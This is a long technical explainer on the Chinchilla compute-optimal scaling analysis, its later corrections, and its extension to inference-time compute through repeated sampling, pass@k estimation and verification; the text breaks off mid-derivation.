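# Extending the Chinchilla compute-optimal analysis to inference-time compute

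## Training compute, inference compute and the problem of dividing a budget

The Chinchilla analysis finds the combination of model size and amount of training text that gives the best language model for a fixed amount of training compute. Within that budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. The analysis is named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained to test its predictions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to inference compute, which is used when people run the trained model. The choices there include how many times the model should attempt a problem and how often to check each attempt. More attempts and more checks both help, but both use compute, so increasing one leaves less of the budget for the other.

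### Parameters, tokens and training loss

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which a standard method splits into "high" and "est". The model computes its probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

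Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model reads real text and computes probabilities for each next token. The training program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, averaged over many tokens. No one has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At one in a hundred it is 4.6, and at certainty it is zero. In the backward pass, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

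Even a perfect predictor could not guess every next word of real text, so its average loss would stay above zero. That loss is the floor, and much of the work on scaling concerns how far a model's loss is above it.

### What a token costs

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (The similar "FLOP/s" is a rate, and describes the speed of a chip.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the count that most later work uses. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is matrix multiplication. Each parameter multiplies one number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. A forward pass therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at every layer the program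 needs derivatives both for the parameters and for the layer's inputs. Together that is 6N per token, and over a whole training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take almost 19 years to do this, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. The formula 6ND is rough but good enough for this purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

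Generating text needs only the forward pass, so a model uses about 2NT FLOP to write T tokens. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to set inference budgets. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and a hundred such answers take 1.4 × 10¹⁶, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But training happens once, while generation continues for as long as people use the model. Setting 6ND equal to 2NT gives T = 3D, so a model of any size has used as much compute for generation as for training once it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 4.2 billion 1,000-token answers.

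Among other things, both formulas omit the compute used for attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. This omission matters more for inference than it did for training, because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the ratio of attention compute to 2N is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it carries for each token). With a width of 4,096, attention adds 2 per cent for a text of 1,024 tokens, but for a text of 100,000 tokens it takes about twice as much compute as everything else combined. So 2N per token is a fair estimate for short solutions to mathematics problems and a serious underestimate for very long reasoning. For this reason, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) keep the attention term in *Large Language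 Monkeys*. They also count the compute for reading the question only once, however many answers the model writes.

The definition of N can also cause confusion. Kaplan and colleagues do not count the parameters in the tables that convert tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues do, though the difference is small for large models. Some recent models also send each token through only part of the network. For these, N in the compute formulas should be the number of parameters active on a token, as Zhao and Ren (2026) define it in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

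FLOP are also a crude measure of cost, according to Brown and colleagues, because hardware can run more efficiently when it produces many answers to one question at the same time than when it produces a single answer.

For some years the question of how to divide inference compute rarely arose, because users mostly let a model make one attempt. It began to matter in practice when repeated sampling became standard and developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six effort settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The amount of compute involved is now large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

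### Samples, and how to get one answer from many

A sample is one independent attempt by a model at a problem. Samples differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the model would write the same solution every time and a second sample would add nothing. A sample can be long. When the task is to fix a bug in a large program, Brown and colleagues count the model's entire session of reading files, editing them and using tools as one sample.

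In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share their findings through a common directory while they worked on a set of novel puzzles. A team of k agents solved as many puzzles as 4k agents working alone, so a law fitted to independent samples would not predict the team's results.

After a model has produced k samples for a problem, the user normally wants one answer, and there are three common ways to get it.

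Extra samples help most when an outside check can recognise any correct solution. Thorough unit tests do this for code, and a proof checker does it for formal mathematics. The user checks each sample and keeps one that passes, so the success rate equals pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k samples is correct.

Many problems have no such check. For these, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed taking the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency, also known as majority voting. They reasoned that several valid routes often lead to the correct answer, whereas mistakes tend to produce different answers. The method needs no extra training or second model. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it cannot be used directly on essays or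 proofs. It also fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right, and more samples then make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

The remaining option is best-of-N, in which a second model, the verifier, scores each sample and the user takes the one with the highest score. Here N is the number of samples, not parameters. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers on solutions labelled by whether they reached the correct answer, and used them to pick from 100 samples per problem. A good verifier can select a correct solution that majority voting would reject because too few samples agree with it. However, the more samples there are, the more likely a flawed verifier is to give a high score to a wrong one.

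The same samples can succeed or fail depending on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem whose answer is 18. Two attempts give 18, five give 26, and the other three each give a different wrong number. With an outside check, the problem is solved, because the check identifies the correct attempts. Majority voting returns 26. Best-of-N succeeds only if the verifier ranks one of the two correct attempts above all eight wrong ones. All three methods use the same compute for sampling, but the compute used for checking may differ.

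Verification can take considerable compute. Early verifiers read a solution and produced a score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it uses 2N FLOPs per token, like any other text generation. Because the reasoning varies between runs, the user can run the verifier several times on the same solution and average the verdicts for a more reliable score. The user therefore has to choose how many solutions to sample, S, and how many verifications to run on each, V, within the inference budget. If S is too small, the samples may not include a correct solution, and even when they do, the verifier may fail to recognise it if V is too small.

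### The common problem

Training and inference now fit a single description. Let x and y be two quantities that each improve performance, and let cost(x, y) be the compute that a given pair uses. The total is fixed at C. The task is to find

x_opt(C), y_opt(C) = the pair with the best performance among all pairs for which cost(x, y) = C

In the Chinchilla study, x is N, y is D, the cost is 6ND, and the best performance is the lowest loss. In the inference version, x and y can be S and V, and the best performance is the highest success rate. The solution is a pair of functions that give the best division at every budget, and so show how the division should change as budgets grow, which is usually what a planner wants to know.

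The best pair normally lies in the middle, because increasing either quantity gives diminishing returns. Take a made-up system whose shortfall from perfect performance is 1/√x + 1/√y and which uses x times y units of compute. With a budget of 10,000 units, choosing x = 1,000 and y = 10 gives a shortfall of 0.35. Choosing x = 100 and y = 100 uses the same compute and gives a shortfall of 0.20, the lowest possible for that budget. If the budget rises to 1,000,000 units, the best choice becomes 1,000 of each, with a shortfall of 0.06.

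Zhao and Ren work through the more general case for model size and data, and the argument holds for any x and y of the same kind. Let the shortfall be A/x^α + B/y^β, with cost still proportional to xy. At the best point, raising x by one per cent must help exactly as much as the matching one per cent cut in y hurts, since otherwise it would pay to shift the balance. That condition is

αA/x^α = βB/y^β

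Combining it with the fixed budget gives x_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and y_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), where ∝ means "is proportional to". Counterintuitively, if α is larger than β, x should grow more slowly than y, because increasing x reduces its part of the shortfall faster, and y has to grow more to reduce the other part.

No such derivation is available for inference. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent and depends on how the user selects the answer. Total compute is also not a simple product of S and V, because each solution uses compute once when it is generated and again every time it is checked. Researchers have to measure whether the best S and V follow equally simple rules.

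### Power laws and allocation exponents

The rules just derived are power laws. A power law is a relation of the form x = m·C^a, in which multiplying C by some factor always multiplies x by a corresponding factor, however large C already is. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log x = log m + a·log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope a. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic, meaning that each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. To fit a power law, researchers usually find the best x at several budgets, plot the points on such a graph, and draw the line that passes closest to them.

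The slope is the allocation exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means that x grows as the square root of the budget, so a budget 100 times larger calls for 10 times as much x. If the cost is proportional to xy, then y must also grow 10-fold, and in general the two exponents must add up to 1. Modest differences in the exponent have large effects over a wide range of budgets. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size at 0.73, which for 100 times the compute means a model 29 times larger trained on only 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated it at about 0.5, which means a model 10 times larger trained on 10 times as many tokens.

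An exponent describes how fast a quantity grows and the constant m sets its level, so two systems can share an exponent of 0.5 while one needs a hundred times as many samples as the other at every budget. Allocation exponents are also easy to confuse with exponents that describe performance, such as the α and β above. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, for example, the loss falls as N to the power −0.076 when data is plentiful, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters if the trend continued that far. It may not, since Zhao and Ren point out that an exponent describes the models and range that were measured, and that a different kind of data or training can change the slope.

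## How Chinchilla finds the best model size and data for a training budget

In 2021 DeepMind published its work on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that it had trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers were using about as much text for models of very different sizes: 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and 270 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Extra compute was going almost entirely into size. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested whether that was the best use of it. They trained over 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and used the results to estimate the exponents a and b in

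N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

They made the estimate in three ways. The first two use different sets of runs, and the third pools them.

### Approach 1: the best run at each budget

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, because large steps make fast progress early but prevent the model from settling at the end. Hoffmann's team lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. They used model sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with schedules of different lengths. The longest schedule covered 16 times as many tokens as the shortest.

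Each run produces a curve of loss against the compute used so far. The curve is jagged because some batches of text are harder to predict than others, so the researchers smoothed it and interpolated between the recorded points. They then read off the loss of every run at 1,500 compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each budget, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. Fitting straight lines to these points on logarithmic axes gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

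The method needs fewer runs because each one gives a loss at thousands of compute budgets. But partway through a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of a run whose schedule ended there. Each model size therefore needed runs with several schedule lengths. The lowest loss at each budget always came from the last 15 per cent of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling.

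### Approach 2: isoFLOP curves

The second approach uses only the final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. The budget and model size together determine the number of training tokens. With 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for instance, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 100 billion tokens, and one with 2 billion can train on 50 billion. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the token count for each run, so no run stopped partway through its schedule.

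Plotting final loss against model size at one budget gives a valley-shaped curve, called an isoFLOP curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small to make use of all the text, and on the right because they are large but have seen too little of it. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best model size, which may fall between two sizes they trained. A real valley is not exactly a parabola, so this introduces a bias. A line through the nine best sizes gave a = 0.49, and the matching token counts gave b = 0.51.

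The Chinchilla paper repeated the procedure with four budgets on each of two other datasets. The exponent a was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on code from GitHub. Of the three approaches, this one carries over most directly to inference because it needs only a measured score for each way of spending a budget, and no theory of how the score should behave.

### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

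The third approach fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fit has to find five numbers: E, A, B, α and β. The researchers chose those that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss across all runs. For the distance they used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate. Because a search of this kind can get stuck at a poor solution, they started it from 4,500 different combinations of values and kept the best result:

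L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best division of a budget follows by calculus. The constraint C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N), so the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and collecting the powers of N on one side gives

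N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

and taking the root gives the best model size. Dividing C/6 by it gives the best number of tokens:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

So a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). They add up to 1 because N times D is proportional to the budget. The unrounded fitted values give a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

The ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^(b−a), which is constant only if both exponents are exactly one half. Under the third fit, the ratio rises by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in compute. This growth compounds over a long extrapolation, as the last column of this table shows.

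| Approach | a | Interval for a | b | Tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best run at each budget | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.50 | 21.2 trillion |
| 2. IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.51 | 26.5 trillion |
| 3. Formula for the loss | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.54 | 94.1 trillion |

The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained by refitting to 100 random subsets of the data. They treated the three results as broadly in agreement, which was accurate enough for the practical question of 2022. But the third interval is suspiciously narrow and does not overlap with the first two. They attributed its lower estimate to a slight bend in the data. The best model size grows a little more slowly at high budgets than a straight line would predict, and the Huber loss gives more weight to the high-budget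 runs, but the main cause turned out to be a fault in the fitting.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Approach 1 implies about 20 tokens per parameter over the whole range of budgets, and this became the rule of thumb that people associate with Chinchilla. Applying it to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP takes one line. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰

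This is a model of 69 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The third fit gave 40 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of this range. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained it on nearly five times as much data.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4 and was worse on four. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of documents. The researchers gave this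 last result less weight because a larger training set is more likely to contain the test documents.

The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence that 70 billion parameters was the right size, since nobody trained a model of 40 or 100 billion with the same compute. Besides dividing its compute differently, Chinchilla used a different optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text, and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In a test with a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and storage clearly beat Gopher's set-up, so they probably account for part of the gain.

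The smaller model also saves compute at inference, which the analysis did not include. At 2N FLOP per token, Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's compute to generate each token. Developers have since overtrained even smaller models to reduce this compute further.

### Why the earlier advice favoured larger models

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent *a* at 0.73 and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". The two studies do not differ much at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan's rule gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters and Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of roughly these two sizes at that budget, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap widens with compute. Extrapolated to Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule gives about 480 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, seven times the size of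 Chinchilla with a seventh of the data.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not hold indefinitely. At some budget, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with the slowly growing dataset that the laws prescribed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They thought that budget was many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher's was already close to it.

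Hoffmann's team attributed the difference from Kaplan's result to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for nearly all runs and took the losses for shorter runs from intermediate points in longer ones. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet decayed. The error is greatest for runs on few tokens, so at small budgets it makes larger models, which train on the fewest tokens, look worse than they are, and the best size look too small. If the estimated best size is too small at low budgets and about right at high ones, it appears to grow faster with budget than it really does.

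This account is plausible, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the token tables, known as embeddings. This hardly matters for a large model, but many of Kaplan's models were tiny, starting at 768 parameters. According to the formula Pearce and Song fitted to Chinchilla's models, embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million.

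The omission matters because embeddings grow more slowly than the rest of the model. If a model keeps its proportions and doubles in width, its embedding tables double while everything else grows eightfold. For example, a model with 1 million parameters outside the embeddings has, by the same formula, 4.7 million inside them. When the first number rises to 8 million, the second rises to 9.5 million, so the whole model grows about threefold. Someone who leaves out the embeddings will record eightfold growth and get too high an exponent for model size.

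To check that this was enough to explain the difference, Pearce and Song used the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Without embeddings, their estimate of the exponent *a* was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the formula they used. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For these, *a* was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

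Pearce and Song also tested the learning-rate explanation with the same small models. Kaplan's kind of schedule gave an exponent of 0.46 and Chinchilla's gave 0.49, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann's team had expected. Tests on models this small cannot rule out a larger effect at scale. But Pearce and Song report that Porian and colleagues, who reproduced Kaplan's study with larger experiments, also found that the most important cause was how compute was counted. The next most important was a warm-up phase (the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models, followed by incomplete tuning of the optimiser. In all these accounts, Kaplan's higher exponent came from the measurements and not from a real difference between the models.

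### The error in the third fit

The disagreement between Approach 3 and the other two remained unexplained until Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This yielded 245 runs. They set aside five with extremely few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

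L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

In the corrected formula, a is 0.513, in line with the first two approaches. At Gopher's training budget, the formula gives a model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla's size and training data.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original, one of which was rounding. The published article gives β as 0.28, while the source file has 0.2849. Because D is so large, the missing digits change the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. They also shift the best model at Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion.

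The more serious fault was in the optimiser, the program that searched for the five numbers. Hoffmann's team had set it to minimise the average error over all runs instead of the sum. Both are smallest at the same point, but the optimiser stops when further steps bring too little improvement, and averaging over some 400 runs makes every improvement about 400 times smaller. The search therefore ended before reaching the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla study, confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

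The same fault explains the narrow intervals. The optimiser also stopped early in each of the 100 refits, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the estimates were almost identical. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a valid interval as narrow as 0.454 to 0.455 would have required about 600,000 training runs. They put the standard error of a at about 0.02, which gives an 80 per cent interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54, about 50 times wider than the original.

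This uncertainty has little effect near the measured budgets but a large one when the fitted line is extended. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or a best model size of 2 trillion down to 0.6 trillion parameters, so a developer planning a run of that size would learn little from these data alone.

The correction also matters because later research has used the third approach the most. Its formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, while the other two approaches give only the best way to divide a budget. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the faulty numbers, including work on balancing training against inference and some of Epoch AI's own studies.

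The corrected formula estimates that Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds 0.08, close to the balance that the derivation requires. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which scores almost eight points higher on MMLU. Even a small improvement takes a lot of compute when the loss is this close to its irreducible minimum. By the same formula, a model with a well-chosen size and amount of data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

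### Miscounted parameters

The parameter counts that the Chinchilla paper lists for 50 models also do not match the dimensions it gives for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula and got a different number for every model. The discrepancy averaged 7.4 per cent and reached 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which counts five matrices in each attention layer instead of four, reproduced 44 of the 50 published figures.

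They then repeated the corrected third fit with each version of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was steadier with the standard formula, falling by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the published counts.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test how wrong they could be before the conclusions changed. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A but not α, so the recommended ratio rises or falls but stays constant across budgets. Random errors mostly widen the intervals. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters affects the conclusions more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so changes the slope of the line. The smallest model in the study had 42 million parameters, and shifts of up to 40 million moved α between 0.20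 and 0.48. With β near its corrected value, a falls from about 0.65 to 0.43 as α rises across that range. The higher value of a comes from subtracting parameters, which is roughly what Kaplan's group did when they left out the embeddings.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for errors in the parameter count, N. But all the tests reuse the same training runs and loss formula, so they cannot show whether the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter holds for other data or whether the formula has the right form.

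### A loss law in which size and data interact

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for size to a term for data. This implies that a given amount of extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption on two newer sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134. They estimated the slopes of the loss directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming any formula, and found that extra text helps larger models more. Their proposed law adds a single exponent, k:

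L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, size and data reinforce each other, as in the equation Kaplan and colleagues used. On the two newer datasets, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

The derivation of the best division still holds after this change, because raising a positive quantity to a positive power and adding a constant does not alter which N minimizes it. The bracket contains the same two terms as before, so the formula a = β/(α+β) still applies. However, different values of α and β now fit the data, so the value of the exponent a changes.

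The new law predicts losses better mainly for unbalanced models, which have very many or very few tokens per parameter. On the larger dataset, the average error fell from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent for models bigger than those in the fit, and from 2.0 to 0.9 per cent for longer training. For the largest runs, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on one dataset, which had only three such runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on the other. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two laws were about equally accurate, so those data gave little reason to prefer a more complicated formula.

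Videau and colleagues also found that they could fit their law with about a tenth of the compute by limiting the runs to small models trained on varying amounts of text and models of varying sizes trained on a little text. This works because varying one quantity while holding the other fixed shows the effect of each. When every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the two effects are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, when fitted to such runs and tested at other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average and Kaplan's formula 50 per cent.

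The choice of law can greatly change the estimate of how best to divide compute between model size and data. On the larger of the two newer datasets, the Chinchilla formula extrapolates to about 380 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a model of about 94 billion parameters. The new law and two estimates that use no formula give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, which implies 290 to 410 billion parameters. Under the new law, a is about 0.55 on this dataset, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as budgets grow. On the other dataset, a is 0.46 and the ratio rises.

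Neither value is far from one half, so equal growth of size and data remains a fair first guess. How far the best split departs from equal growth seems to depend on the text and the training recipe. Videau and colleagues warn that poorly tuned learning rates or batch sizes alone can change the apparent interaction between size and data and move the best ratio. The estimate of the floor E is even less certain. On the larger dataset, it was 0.45 under the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 under the new law, because no run came close enough to the floor to determine its value.

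## Success rate in place of loss

To apply the Chinchilla procedure to inference, researchers need a measure other than loss. Sampling a model a hundred times doesn't change its parameters, so its loss on a given text stays the same, but the chance that at least one attempt solves the problem rises. This success rate is coarser than loss, because each attempt only passes or fails, whereas every token contributes a finely graded number to the loss. The test sets are also small. On a set of 128 problems, solving one more adds 0.8 percentage points. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its curve must flatten, and how it flattens depends on how hard the individual problems are for the model.

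### Pass@k and its estimator

Let p_i be the probability that one sample solves problem i. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Pass@k, or coverage, is the chance that at least one succeeds, averaged over the problems:

pass@k = average over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Take a test set of just two problems, an easy one with p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.001.

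| Samples k | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.82 |

Ten samples are almost certain to solve the easy problem, so nearly all further gains come from the hard one. The average success rate of a single sample (pass@1) is therefore a poor predictor of how much more samples will help. Two problems with p = 0.25 each would have the same pass@1 as this pair, but a pass@10 of 0.94.

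In practice nobody knows p_i. The obvious estimate is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula, but on average this gives too low a pass@k. For the hard problem above, 100 samples usually contain no correct one, and the estimate of pass@100 is then zero. Averaged over all possible outcomes it comes to about 0.06, when the true value is 0.095. Brown and colleagues avoided the bias with an estimator that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for models that write code:

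estimate of pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded samples that contain no correct one. With ten samples, two of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. With thousands of samples, the two binomial coefficients become too large to handle, so programs instead multiply the c factors (1 − k/j), with j running from n−c+1 to n. The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, and estimating pass@k for larger k requires extrapolation.

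### The coverage curves of 2024

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five tasks, using models that are now long outdated. Two tasks each had 128 short-answer mathematics questions, one set from GSM8K (school level) and the other from the harder MATH. The others were 130 problems to prove in the formal language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), 140 competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). For SWE-bench Lite, they drew 250 samples per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. For the other four tasks, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

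Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9 per cent with one sample to 56 per cent with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M went from 0.27 per cent on MATH to 57 per cent after 10,000 samples. On CodeContests, however, no Pythia model solved any problems.

To describe the curves, the researchers borrowed a formula that OpenAI had used to relate GPT-4's coding results to training compute, and put the number of samples in the place of compute. With g and h as positive constants to be fitted, it is

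pass@k ≈ exp(−g·k^(−h))

This is an exponentiated power law, in which the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports g = 4.11 and h = 0.37 for Pythia-12B on MATH. These values give a coverage of 1.6 per cent with one sample, 47 per cent with 100 and 87 per cent with 10,000.

The fit is looser than those for training loss. For Pythia-160M, the constants from the same study give 0.14 per cent and 61 per cent at the two ends of the curve, while the measured values are 0.27 and 57 per cent. Brown and colleagues note that the smaller Llama model's curve on MiniF2F-MATH does not follow the formula closely. The formula also always approaches 100 per cent, which is impossible on some test sets. The larger Llama model solved every GSM8K problem except one, which had a wrong reference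 answer. A mislabelled problem sets a minimum failure rate, much as E sets a minimum loss.

They also noticed that models from one family have curves of similar shape on a logarithmic axis, shifted sideways. The similarity is only rough. If it were exact, moving from one level of coverage to another would take the same multiple of samples for every model in the family, and h would be the same for all of them. The fitted h for the Pythia models on MATH instead rises steadily with size, from 0.19 at 70 million parameters to 0.37 at 12 billion, so larger models in this family gain more from each tenfold increase in samples.

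### Why the average does not fall exponentially

A power law is odd here because, on any single problem, each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by the same factor, 1 − p. That chance therefore falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had repeatedly sent to commercial models to get past their safeguards. The failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems, but for most models the average over problems followed a power law.

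Their explanation is that problems vary in difficulty, and a few have an extremely small p. After k samples, a model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and probably not those whose p is well below it. The remaining failures are roughly the problems with p under 1/k, so how fast the average falls depends on how quickly that group shrinks as k grows.

The argument takes only a few lines of calculus, which *More Bang for the Buck* sets out most briefly. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across problems, so that f shows how common each level of difficulty is. The average failure rate is

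R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

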